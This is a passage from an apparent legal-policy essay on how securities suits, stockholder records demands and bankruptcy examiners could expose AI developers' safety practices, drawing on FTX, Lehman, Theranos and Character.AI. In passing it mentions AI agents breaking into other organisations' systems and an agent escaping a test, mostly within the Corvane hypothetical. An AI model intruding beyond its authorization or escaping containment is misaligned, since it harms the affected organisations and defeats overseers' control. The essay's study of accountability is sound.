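Board minutes may become less candid now that they matter more. Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend drafting minutes "with care" and resisting requests for emails. Weil Gotshal (2021) gave similar advice in response to the Boeing ruling, telling directors to document their safety oversight in a form they could show to stockholders. Some boards will discuss safety more as a result, but others may only have their lawyers write better minutes, and a stockholder who sees only the minutes will struggle to tell the difference.

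### Suing over what a company said

Boeing's investors also brought a securities class action, which was still under way after the directors settled, according to Lubitz's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*. Such a suit challenges the company's statements, and any money recovered goes to people who traded the stock.

A false statement can support a securities suit only if it is material. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), that means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think the truth significantly changed the total mix of available information. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of a $20 billion loss has an expected cost of $200 million, which might be material to a small developer and trivial to a very large one. Because the test is about what matters to investors,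 a developer might conceal a model's danger to the public without hiding anything material, if it was unlikely ever to pay for the harm.

Courts also dismiss claims over vague statements such as "Safety is our top priority," which lawyers call puffery, because investors aren't supposed to rely on them. A plaintiff therefore needs a statement about safety that can be checked.

The hardest part of a securities suit over a company's safety statement is getting the records that would prove the statement false. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, discovery normally stops until the judge has decided any motion to dismiss, although the company must preserve its evidence. The complaint must still identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and give facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness. Lawyers therefore depend on former employees, leaks, press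 reports and government investigations. A demand to inspect company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law could help, but the company can restrict how a stockholder uses what she inspects.

### Three published statements

On the cover of its filing to go public, Anthropic describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility." This is puffery, because even a stockholder who thought the commitment was weak could not use any internal document to prove the sentence false.

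OpenAI's 2025 statement that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results for its o3 and o4-mini models is much easier to check against internal records. Nothing public suggests that the statement was false. If it were, an investor would still have to show why one missed review mattered financially, perhaps because it revealed that OpenAI's controls did not work or exposed the company to penalties. Courts usually presume that buyers of widely traded stock relied on public statements because the market price reflects them. OpenAI's stock was private, so a buyer would generally have to prove that she relied on the statement herself.

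Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2," is harder to classify because it contains a number, but the number is an estimate, and courts treat estimates largely as opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Anthropic's public statement left out how close its private estimate was to two. A plaintiff could cite that omission, though Anthropic could reply that it thought the estimate was probably too high.

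Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. If he is right, a larger speed-up might be material because investors would welcome it, even though the same fact could alarm a safety researcher. The stock price could then rise, and the people with a complaint would be those who had sold their shares too cheaply.

### Anthropic's filing to go public

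Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October. Its risk factors include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), which few companies warn investors about. Mowshowitz found the discussion brief and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about risks to people other than investors, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The omission is unsurprising, since a prospectus is meant to inform people buying stock, but it limits what securities law can reveal.

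False statements in the filing are still legally riskier for Anthropic than false statements in a system card. Once the filing takes effect, people who buy the new shares can sue over a material falsehood without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company's warning may mislead investors if it presents a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If Corvane warned that it "could" someday release a model before finishing its tests, investors could object that it had already done so with Tern.

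The new stockholders will have very little voting power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public stockholders therefore can't replace a board that neglects safety, even if they all agree. They still have inspection rights, since section 220 applies to "any stockholder," so a demand for records may be more useful than a vote to someone with one share.

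### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has filed too, but confidentially. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a draft and had not decided when to go public (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Outsiders get no safety information from a confidential draft, but the company would have to publish its filing at least fifteen days before it began marketing the shares to investors.

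OpenAI's stockholders can already use section 220 unless they have validly waived that right. Duane Morris notes that one court left open whether a stockholder can waive it by contract. Stockholders would have little trouble showing a credible basis for a demand about the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI has admitted its part in it.

However, stockholders may be unable to get the records they most want. The safety committee that can halt OpenAI's releases belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Section 220 covers a corporation's own records and some of its subsidiaries' records, but not its parent's, so the committee's minutes would probably be excluded unless the company's own board had received them. Similarly, Anthropic's briefings to its Long-Term Benefit Trust are not board materials unless the board also received them, so a stockholder might have to prove a compelling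 need to see them.

### What it means to be a benefit corporation

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. That commitment helps a stockholder argue that safety is as central to Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell.

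The shareholder would still need evidence that the directors failed to monitor safety. Both companies have formal safety reviews, so it would be difficult to claim that they had no reporting system. A claim that directors ignored warnings seems more promising. Helen Toner's testimony that OpenAI's directors often learned of important events from Twitter is the sort of evidence the shareholder would look for, but it concerned the nonprofit's board before the 2025 restructuring.

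Courts are also more willing to hold directors responsible when the company has broken the law than when it has taken a bad risk. Hackers had used software made by SolarWinds to reach the company's customers, and in 2022 a Chancery judge dismissed an oversight suit against its directors. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the stockholders had not alleged that the company broke any law. New AI safety laws could therefore strengthen oversight claims.

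Stockholders can separately sue directors for failing to balance profit and public benefit, but Delaware requires them to own at least 2% of the shares. That would be about $17 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation O'Brien reported for OpenAI. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so going public would make these suits far easier to bring. Winning one would still be hard, because the law protects informed decisions by directors who have no personal stake in them.

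### Whether liability makes companies say less

The usual objection is that companies will respond to shareholder demands and suits by publishing less. Lawyers can check hundreds of statements in a detailed system card but almost nothing in a general promise to be responsible.

Securities law rewards silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence violates the main antifraud rule only if it makes something the company said misleading. Listed companies also get some protection for predictions and plans that come with adequate warnings. This protection may cover a statement like "we will test before release," but it does not cover a claim that the testing was done. A lawyer might well advise a developer to make promises and avoid reporting whether it kept them.

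Developers can't avoid every specific statement, because California now requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework and explain material changes to it. But a developer could still write its framework vaguely, and much of the valuable detail in system cards and incident reports goes beyond what the law requires. The objection is therefore strongest for these voluntary details, which are also the easiest for outsiders to check against internal records.

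## How bankruptcy investigations expose a company's conduct

A stockholder who demands records has to get them from the managers whose conduct she wants to examine. If the company goes bankrupt, those managers may lose control of the records, and their replacements sometimes have good reasons to publish the worst of what they find.

### How collapse opens the files

Chapter 11 is the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company reorganize or wind down under court supervision. When a company enters chapter 11, everything it owns becomes part of the estate, including its emails, databases, test results and any legal claims it has against former executives.

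Existing managers normally keep running a company after it files for chapter 11, and they have much the same reasons for secrecy as before. They are more likely to lose control when somebody suspects fraud, either because lenders and directors push them out or because a judge appoints a trustee. In chapter 7, where the company is liquidated, a trustee always takes over.

In Temple Law School's *Third Circuit Rules Examiner Mandatory in FTX Bankruptcy* (2024), the bankruptcy scholar Jonathan Lipson describes how Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, signed over his powers to John Ray, a specialist in failed companies, in the early hours of 11 November 2022. Ray immediately put nearly all of FTX's more than 100 companies into chapter 11.

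A bankruptcy trustee also gains control of the company's attorney-client privilege. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the former lawyer of a failed commodity broker refused to answer 23 of a federal regulator's questions, citing attorney-client privilege. The broker's trustee waived the privilege, and the Supreme Court held that he could. It reasoned that a company's privilege belongs to whoever manages the company now, and that a trustee could hardly investigate former directors if they could keep the company's legal advice from him.

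So a trustee running Corvane could read the engineer's confidential question about Tern to the company's lawyer, and the lawyer's answer, and publish both if that helped the estate. The ruling doesn't cover advice that an executive got from a personal lawyer. Executives sometimes argue that the company's lawyers also represented them personally, as Elizabeth Holmes did over messages with lawyers for her blood-testing company, Theranos. A magistrate judge rejected her argument in 2021.

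Investigators can also compel people outside the company to help. Under Bankruptcy Rule 2004, anyone with a stake in the case can ask the judge to order almost anyone to produce documents or testify under oath about the company's conduct, property or finances. They don't have to file a lawsuit first, so they don't have to survive a motion to dismiss. FTX's lawyers got more than 183,000 documents from a single law firm this way, according to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024). The rule works less well abroad. A Swiss law firm refused to produce anything without permission from the last remaining director of FTX's European company, who did not give it.

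Papers filed in a bankruptcy case are public by statute, with exceptions that include trade secrets and defamatory material. But as in an ordinary lawsuit, most of what investigators collect never appears in a public filing.

### Who writes the account

The new managers usually publish the first account. They have the files and the passwords, and they have to explain to the court and the creditors why the money is gone. But the estate can often sue the former managers, so the new managers gain from making them look bad. The new managers are also unlikely to dwell on their own mistakes or their lawyers'.

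Unlike the new managers, examiners have no stake in the result. They often say whether the estate has "colorable" claims, meaning claims plausible enough to be worth pursuing. Their findings are among the better evidence a bankruptcy produces, at least where they looked at the underlying evidence themselves. These findings are still weaker than a verdict, because nobody cross-examines an examiner's witnesses, and the people an examiner criticizes may get no chance to respond before the report is published.

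Lawsuits by a litigation trust come last. The plan that ends a chapter 11 case can transfer the estate's legal claims to such a trust, often along with the company's records and attorney-client privilege. The trust then sues former executives, auditors and lawyers, and pays creditors from whatever it wins. Its complaints can quote internal messages at length, but their claims are allegations until a court rules on them, and they come from a party that profits from winning.

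### When a court must appoint an examiner

Under section 1104(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, the court "shall" order an examination if a party to the case requests one and the company owes more than $5 million in fixed, unsecured debts. Debts to insiders and debts for goods, services and taxes don't count towards the $5 million. The request must come before the court approves a plan, and the court can't order an examination if it has already ordered a trustee. The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that monitors bankruptcies, chooses the examiner, subject to the judge's approval.

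Congress expected examiners to be routine in large cases, but Lipson found them in only 48 of 1,225 chapter 11 cases from 1991 to 2010. Parties asked for one in 104 of those cases. Many judges treated the appointment as optional even when the debts were large enough to require it.

In the FTX case, the US Trustee asked for an examiner three weeks after the filing. FTX's new managers and the official committee representing its creditors opposed the request. FTX's lawyers argued that Ray was independent of the old management and was already doing an examiner's job. The judge agreed and refused the request in February 2023.

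In January 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, reversed the bankruptcy judge, ruling that the word "shall" gave him no choice but to order an examination. The court also thought that an examiner could help people outside the case, since a public report on how FTX used its own crypto token to inflate its value might alert investors to similar risks at other companies. But the statute requires only such an investigation "as is appropriate," so the judge still sets its scope and budget. A judge who doesn't want an examination can therefore order a very small one. In Spirit Airlines' second bankruptcy, which began in 2025, the examiner got $1.25 million and 45 days, according to ION Analytics' *From FTX to Purdue*.

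### Lehman Brothers

The best-known examiner's report, on the investment bank Lehman Brothers, shows what an investigation with plenty of time and money can do. Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, and its examiner, Anton Valukas, published the report in March 2010. It ran to about 2,200 pages, drew on more than 250 interviews and cost the estate over $30 million.

Valukas exposed a practice that Lehman's staff called Repo 105. Banks routinely borrow cash for a few days by handing over securities and agreeing to buy them back, and they normally record this as a loan. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash and recorded the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of a quarter, then borrowed again after the quarter ended to buy the securities back. In mid-2008 this removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet it reported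 to investors.

In May 2008, a Lehman executive named Matthew Lee sent managers a letter questioning the bank's accounts, and he later mentioned Repo 105 to its auditor, Ernst & Young. The public did not learn about Repo 105 until 22 months after his letter. Valukas found colorable claims against several executives and Ernst & Young, which defended its work. Prosecutors never charged Lehman's leaders.

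### What the FTX investigations found

Ray's team published its first long report, at 39 pages, in April 2023, five months after the collapse. *FTX execs 'joked internally' about losing track of millions in assets* (Daniel, 2023) summarized it. FTX had no complete list of its employees, and 56 of its companies had produced no financial statements. Staff submitted expenses, sometimes for tens of millions of dollars, in a Slack channel, and managers approved them with emoji. Bankman-Fried wrote to colleagues, "We sometimes find $50m of assets lying around that we lost track of."

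FTX advertised itself as a safe place to keep crypto, but its new managers found that it kept most of its assets in "hot wallets," which are connected to the internet and easier to steal from. They could check this against FTX's own systems instead of relying on anyone's memory. They had less evidence about many of its loans and transfers, because FTX had kept informal records or none. Even with access to all of a company's files, new managers may be unable to reconstruct a decision that nobody wrote down.

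Ray's report was an opponent's account, and Bankman-Fried had pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him of fraud that November, which supports the report's main accusation that FTX misused its customers' money. But the jurors did not have to decide whether FTX's bookkeeping was bad.

The examiner, former prosecutor Robert Cleary, started much later. The judge approved him in March 2024, and he filed his first report in May. His instructions were mainly to summarize other people's investigations and recommend further work. He generally did not interview witnesses, nor did he read original documents that FTX's lawyers or the government had already reviewed. Most of the facts below therefore come from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for FTX's new managers.

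#### Whistleblowers

FTX kept no record of employees' complaints. Quinn Emanuel found the complaints by reading all the severance agreements and asking why the company had paid. The law firm identified settlements worth more than $25 million with seven people who had alleged wrongdoing.

One employee had worked at FTX's American exchange for less than two months, on a $200,000 salary, and alleged insider trading and market manipulation. FTX paid $1.8 million without investigating. It then hired the employee's law firm for five years at more than $200,000 a month. By the time of the bankruptcy, the firm had produced one three-page memo, written by a non-lawyer. FTX fired another employee, a lawyer at its sister company Alameda, after the lawyer raised concerns about how Alameda handled customers' money. The lawyer had worked there for less than three months, and the settlement was for $2 million.

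A large settlement doesn't prove that a complaint was right, and some of the complainants had problems of their own. Lawyers for FTX and for its creditors later concluded that FTX had dismissed one of them for inappropriate conduct. But that person had also alleged that FTX was mixing customers' money with its own, which turned out to be central to the fraud. Cleary reported no sign that FTX's lawyers had tried to find out whether the allegation was true.

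An outsider probably could not have learned any of this while FTX was still operating, because the people who complained had settled and the company had no reason to publish the agreements.

#### Law firms

Quinn Emanuel also investigated 145 law firms that had worked for FTX. It sorted them by how much FTX had paid them and how closely their work related to the suspected misconduct. It sent its formal demands for documents to the top group. Most of the firms' work had nothing to do with the misconduct.

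The exception that attracted the most attention was "Law Firm-1," which had received more than $22 million. Cleary withheld its name, but ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* reported that details in the text clearly identified it as Fenwick & West. According to Cleary, the firm's lawyers were directly involved in loans that moved at least $2 billion among FTX's companies and into executives' personal accounts, and in settlements meant to silence credible whistleblowers. Fenwick said it stood behind the integrity of its work and noted, correctly, that Cleary had made no finding of wrongdoing. A lawyer can draft a loan agreement without knowing that the money belongs to customers, so what Fenwick's lawyers knew is best judged by people who have read their messages.

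The law firm Fenwick & West often used Signal to talk to people at FTX. Of the 144 Signal chats the firm had produced by early 2024, only 18 still had any messages in them. Daniel Friedberg, a former Fenwick partner who became FTX's chief compliance officer in America, had deleted files and the Signal app from his work laptop. But the laptop belonged to FTX's bankruptcy estate, and the estate's experts recovered messages from it. FTX used them in a suit accusing him of malpractice and of helping to pay off whistleblowers.

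#### Who pays for the public interest

Cleary concluded that the existing investigations were adequate on almost every subject. He recommended three further inquiries, costing up to $2.4 million, and filed a second report later in 2024. His findings partly support the people who had called an examiner unnecessary. But an examiner given two months, mainly to review other people's investigations, is fairly likely to find them adequate.

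In *FTX'd*, Lipson and Skeel make the second argument about Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that advised FTX before its collapse and then ran its bankruptcy. They present evidence that the firm had undisclosed potential conflicts of interest, and complain that Cleary largely exonerated it while addressing little of that evidence. They blame the examination's narrow scope and short schedule on the firm's resistance to an examiner. Sullivan & Cromwell said it welcomed Cleary's rejection of "various baseless allegations." Lipson is not a neutral observer, since he had argued in the Third Circuit for appointing an examiner. He and Skeel also interviewed Bankman-Fried and his parents, while the firm declined to talk to them.

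Everyone in a bankruptcy appeals to the public interest, but the estate pays for work done in the public's name, which leaves less for creditors. Lipson and Skeel write that Sullivan & Cromwell had billed over $200 million by May 2024, some of it for helping prosecutors. They see no observable economic benefit to the estate from that help. It contributed to a fraud conviction, which benefited the public, but FTX's customers paid for it. They could bear the expense unusually well because FTX's estate, unlike most, eventually recovered enough to repay them the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX filed.

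### First Brands runs out of money

First Brands, which made car parts such as Fram filters, filed for chapter 11 in September 2025 with about $14 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities. It soon accused its founder, Patrick James, of using nonexistent invoices to raise billions of dollars, which he denies.

The First Brands examination began with far less resistance than FTX's. The US Trustee and a creditor asked for an examiner in October, and in November the main parties agreed on what the examiner would investigate and a budget of up to $7 million. The examiner also had to consult First Brands and its creditors on a detailed work plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Judge Approves Examiner to Probe Fraud Allegations* (2025). Judge Christopher Lopez approved Martin De Luca as examiner in January 2026.

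De Luca filed a report on 27 April but called it interim because he had spent the budget with significant work left. He identified 36 transfers between 2021 and 2025, worth $720 million, to James or companies James controlled, according to Truck Parts and Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy*. He also explained how lenders could have missed the alleged fraud. Witnesses told him that American lenders bought the right to collect on invoices they typically never saw, according to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*. The lenders relied on spreadsheets that First Brands staff had prepared by hand. In Europe, banks could often pull the data directly from a company's accounting system, and some turned First Brands down after noticing problems.

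These findings are useful, but the missing work makes several of them hard to assess. James replied that about $600 million had gone back to First Brands and that De Luca should have counted it. His objection had merit. According to *Judge Lopez Denies Confirmation of FBG Debtors' Plan* (Salls, 2026), First Brands' own interim chief executive later acknowledged that about $592 million had come back to the company from James's trust, and that figure covered only part of the period. This doesn't clear James, since money can flow both ways in a fraud, but he clearly did not end up with $720 million.

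De Luca's comments on the auditor, BDO, have a similar problem. A former executive told him First Brands had picked BDO because it was less rigorous and would let the company "do what we want with these guys." BDO replied that De Luca had not interviewed its staff or read its files and was repeating hearsay from people involved in the fraud. De Luca himself said he needed to do more work before judging the audits. Two days after he filed the report, investment funds that had bought First Brands' debt sued BDO, according to Accounting Today's *First Brands creditor sues auditor BDO over missed red flags*. Discovery in that suit may answer the questions he could not afford to pursue.

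De Luca thought he needed about 90 more days and asked to raise the cap to $10 million. The lenders objected, arguing that First Brands could not pay for both a larger investigation and a plan to end the case, that an increase required their consent, and that De Luca had knowingly overspent, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Lenders Oppose Budget Hike for Fraud Investigation* (2026). On 18 June Lopez refused the increase, noting that his November order had set the limit at $7 million (Bloomberg Law, *First Brand Examiner Loses Bid for More Funds in Fraud Probe*, 2026).

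The plan failed anyway. It would have put $75 million into a litigation trust to sue James and others, but the trust would have had to win about $1.9 billion to fully repay the bankruptcy's own unpaid costs and other priority debts. On 24 August Lopez found a recovery that large too uncertain and decided to move the case to chapter 7. "Unfortunately, time was not on the debtor's side," he said (Knauth, 2026, *Judge rejects First Brands’ plan to pay down debts by pursuing lawsuits*).

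In chapter 7, a trustee will control the company's files and attorney-client privilege, and must investigate its finances. But a court can order an examiner only in chapter 11, and First Brands had hundreds of millions of dollars in unpaid bills from the bankruptcy itself. The remaining facts may now be most likely to emerge in the criminal case against James, who has pleaded not guilty.

### Why examiners mostly look at money

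Bankruptcy examiners can investigate more than a company's finances. Section 1104(c) of the Bankruptcy Code covers "fraud, dishonesty, incompetence, misconduct, mismanagement," which is broad enough to include a company ignoring its own safety tests. But the judge decides which of these the examiner investigates, usually after hearing from the people who will pay for the investigation.

Those people are mostly creditors. If an examiner finds that an executive took $50 million, the estate can sue to get it back. If the examiner finds that the company misled the public about a danger, and nobody can recover money for it, the creditors have paid for information that benefits other people. The agreed scope for First Brands covered three topics, all about financing. The lenders and the company were willing to put $75 million into a trust that might win them money, but not to spend another $3 million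 to finish De Luca's report.

That seems a reasonable choice for lenders facing huge losses, and an examiner can't simply overrule them. Cleary wrote that examiners "do not have free rein" to look into any matter of public interest, and he investigated only the subjects the judge had assigned.

Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy suggests that investigations don't necessarily focus more on safety when the creditors are the people who got hurt. In 2021 the father of someone who had died of an accidental opioid overdose asked for an examiner, and got one. The judge had the examiner investigate whether the Sackler family had influenced the committee that negotiated the family's settlement with the company, not how Purdue had sold its opioids. ION Analytics reports that the examiner found no fault with the settlement, which the Supreme Court later blocked.

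Financial investigators sometimes find evidence of other conduct. Quinn Emanuel learned what FTX's employees had complained about while looking into payments. A safety warning that led to a severance payment could come to light in the same way, but an ignored warning that cost the company nothing probably would not.

### The Theranos database

All of this assumes that the records survive until somebody independent takes control of them. At Theranos, the most important ones did not.

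Theranos claimed to run accurate tests on a few drops of blood. Its laboratory database held patients' results and quality-control data, so it was the best source on how often the tests were wrong. In 2018 federal prosecutors subpoenaed a copy. According to filings in their case against Elizabeth Holmes, the company, which was closing down, delivered an encrypted copy at the end of August and dismantled the original system a few days later. The prosecutors then found that they needed another key to open the copy, and nobody could supply it.

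Prosecutors said that Theranos had destroyed the database. Holmes's lawyers said that the government had been slow to secure evidence that might have helped her, and asked the court to exclude evidence about inaccurate tests. Judge Edward Davila refused in August 2021, finding no bad faith by the government. His ruling didn't settle whether anyone at Theranos had meant to make the data unreadable.

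In September 2018, Theranos used an assignment for the benefit of creditors instead of filing for federal bankruptcy. Under this state-law procedure, a company picks a private firm to sell its assets and pay its debts. The US Trustee has no role, and nobody can demand an examiner. Even a chapter 11 filing that September would have come too late to preserve the system, which had already been dismantled.

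Prosecutors had to prove their case with other evidence, including testimony from patients and former laboratory staff. In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients. Six months later, another jury convicted her former deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients, so the database was not essential to proving fraud against patients. Without it, however, nobody can count how many patients got a wrong result.

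## What the bankruptcy of an AI developer would and would not reveal

The Theranos database could have shown how often the company's blood tests were wrong. No AI company's bankruptcy has yet given outsiders a comparable record. None of the leading AI developers has gone bankrupt, and the smaller companies that failed have revealed much more about their finances than about their technology.

### The AI companies that have failed

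Builder.ai, a British startup backed by Microsoft and once valued by investors at about $1.5 billion, claimed that its AI did much of the work of building an app. In May 2025 one of its lenders, Viola Credit, seized $37 million from its accounts, leaving it with $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Builder.ai entered chapter 7 in Delaware the next month. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) reported that the company had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%. TechSpot gave consistent figures of $220 million for the projection and $55 million for audited revenue. Builder.ai also allegedly swapped nearly identical invoices with VerSe for services that neither company had provided. A co-founder of VerSe called the allegations "absolutely baseless."

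The most famous claim about Builder.ai's technology was that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be its AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* drew on interviews with several former Builder.ai engineers and concluded that the claim was untrue. Neither the claim nor the correction seems to have come from the bankruptcy. A chapter 7 trustee studying the invoices to look for money has little reason to find out how much of the code the AI wrote.

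Babylon Health, whose app gave medical advice, is a similar case. In 2018 it claimed that its AI had scored above the average pass mark on questions like those in the exam for British general practitioners, but doctors disputed the comparison. When Babylon collapsed in 2023, administrators sold its British business, and its American companies entered chapter 7. The proceedings produced no well-known finding about the AI's accuracy.

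Character.AI is a better guide to what a larger case might look like, because families had already sued it over the safety of its chatbots. It filed for chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a detailed account of its finances. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes the figures from 404 Media, reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August. To save money, it had stopped developing its own models and was adapting open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Many employees had quit because they doubted the company would survive.

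The case has revealed less about safety, and most of what is known comes from the states opposing the sale of users' chats. The data for sale included risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The scores suggest that the company had some system for noticing users in trouble, but they don't show what it did when a score was high.

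The states also allege that Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures and legal exposure that it did not share with the court, the states or its users. If they are right, an account of those failures already exists. It may be in the confidential list of exceptions that usually accompanies a seller's promises in this kind of contract.

Another set of records could help settle whether Character.AI trained its models on children's conversations without proper consent, as Kentucky alleges. According to the states' filings, cited in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), the company assured its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants someone to review these records before any sale.

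There may not be time for an examiner to investigate. Character.ai's auction took place on 1 December, only seven weeks after the filing, and nobody had requested an examiner when the case began. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the platform and the models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a permanent license to some of the intellectual property, along with "certain Company claims," for $20 million. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

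### How likely a larger failure is

Startups with high computing bills and little revenue will probably keep failing. Character.AI spent about $7 million a month on computing in the first eight months of 2026, while its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also blamed its legal costs, but considered the business unsustainable even without them.

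Koebler argued that many AI companies have costs like these, and that the leading developers differ mainly in having more cash. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising revenue, so a bankruptcy there would probably require the parent company to fail, which seems very unlikely at present. OpenAI and Anthropic are more vulnerable because they have relied on repeated investment, but investors who valued OpenAI at $852 billion evidently did not expect the money to run out. If it did, a larger company would probably try to buy a leading developer before it reached bankruptcy court. Outsiders can check Anthropic's debts in its public filing, but they have less information about OpenAI's because its draft filing is still confidential.

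### A hypothetical case

Suppose Corvane, the hypothetical developer of Tern, has become a leading AI company. Agents running on Tern break into forty hospitals' computer systems. Customers leave, lenders refuse to lend more, and Corvane files for chapter 11. A restructuring specialist replaces the chief executive.

The filing immediately stops the hospitals' lawsuits against Corvane and the discovery in them. The hospitals instead file claims against the estate and compete with the other creditors for whatever is left. A state's suit to enforce its consumer-protection law can usually continue, although the state can't collect money outside the bankruptcy.

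FTX's new managers gained from exposing the old ones. At Corvane, though, proof that nobody had tested Tern properly would strengthen the hospitals' claims and leave less for the other creditors, so the new managers might end up defending a launch they had nothing to do with. But they could also sue the former directors for ignoring warnings and collect from the directors' insurers, as Boeing's shareholders did on Boeing's behalf. The documents that supported this suit would often support the hospitals' claims too.

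The answers in this table are estimates for the hypothetical case.

| Question | Record | Who would control it | Would creditors pay to examine it? | Would it become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Corvane test Tern before release? | Dated test results, with the model version | The new managers or a trustee | The hospitals might; lenders would not | Perhaps, if the hospitals' claims reach a hearing |
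| Did executives overrule staff warnings? | Messages, release approvals, severance agreements | The new managers or a trustee, who could also waive privilege | Probably, to support a suit against directors | In fragments, quoted in a complaint |
| How many incidents did Corvane log? | Incident log and monitoring alerts | The new managers or a trustee | Only for incidents with a victim | The number of victims, perhaps; near misses, probably not |
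| Did safety work get the resources Corvane promised? | Budgets, staffing lists, usage logs from computing clusters | The new managers or a trustee; cloud companies would have their own bills | For total spending, yes; for safety's share, no | Totals, almost certainly; safety's share, only by chance |

If the estate still has the released version of Tern, an expert can run the tests again, which the Theranos investigators could not do. New tests could show whether the missing results would have been alarming, but not what Corvane knew on 1 March. Somebody would have to pay for the computing time and for people who understand the results. The hospitals have the strongest reason to pay, though they may prefer to settle together for a fixed sum.

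Evidence of overruled warnings is the most likely to interest creditors. An engineer's warning and her manager's reply would be valuable in a suit against directors, and the estate could add the legal advice the directors received. The public would first read this evidence in the complaint, and might never read anything else if the directors' insurers then settled.

Bankruptcy could help establish how many incidents occurred. A company in chapter 11 must notify its known creditors, including people who may have a claim against it. Those it fails to notify may keep the right to pursue their claims later. If Corvane's log listed sixty organizations whose systems its agents had entered, the company would have a strong legal reason to notify all sixty, including twenty that had never noticed the intrusion. Victims could learn more from these notices than from California's complaint against OpenAI,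 which does not name the affected organizations. A judge might still keep the names out of the public file, and Corvane would have nobody to notify about an agent that escaped from a test without harming anyone.

Resources are the easiest subject to start with, because a bankrupt company has to disclose its finances anyway. But the figures from Adams that Bot Mutiny reports are for computing and salaries as a whole. Corvane could publish equally detailed totals without revealing whether its safety researchers got the computing time they had been promised. The usage logs would show this, but creditors looking for missing money would rarely need to separate out the safety researchers' share.

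### What could keep the records private

The surest way to avoid disclosure in bankruptcy is to sell the company first. A buyer would take over Corvane's records and its privilege, and no court would supervise an investigation. A deal short of a full purchase can also remove much of what made a company valuable. In 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's founders in a $2.7 billion deal, Futurism reports, and the company began moving away from making its own models. By the time it went bankrupt, two of the people who knew most about its early decisions had been working elsewhere for about two years. Investigators can still compel former executives to testify, but someone must be willing to pay for it.

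A sale during the bankruptcy can prevent scrutiny of the files almost as effectively. Character.AI set out to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In the contract signed in November, the company made promises about users' consent, age checks and its treatment of minors. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that those promises would expire when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order protecting the buyer from liability for earlier chats. These terms make a struggling business easier to sell, since few people would pay for an app that came with unlimited lawsuits, but they also leave the buyer with little reason to investigate what happened before the sale.

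If a rival bought Corvane's models and safety records, it would learn the test results and could keep them private. Legal claims can also be sold, and because the owner of a claim decides whether to sue, a buyer can prevent discovery by dropping the claim. Character.AI's announcement does not identify the claims that Disney is buying, and Disney may only want to end a dispute over its own characters.

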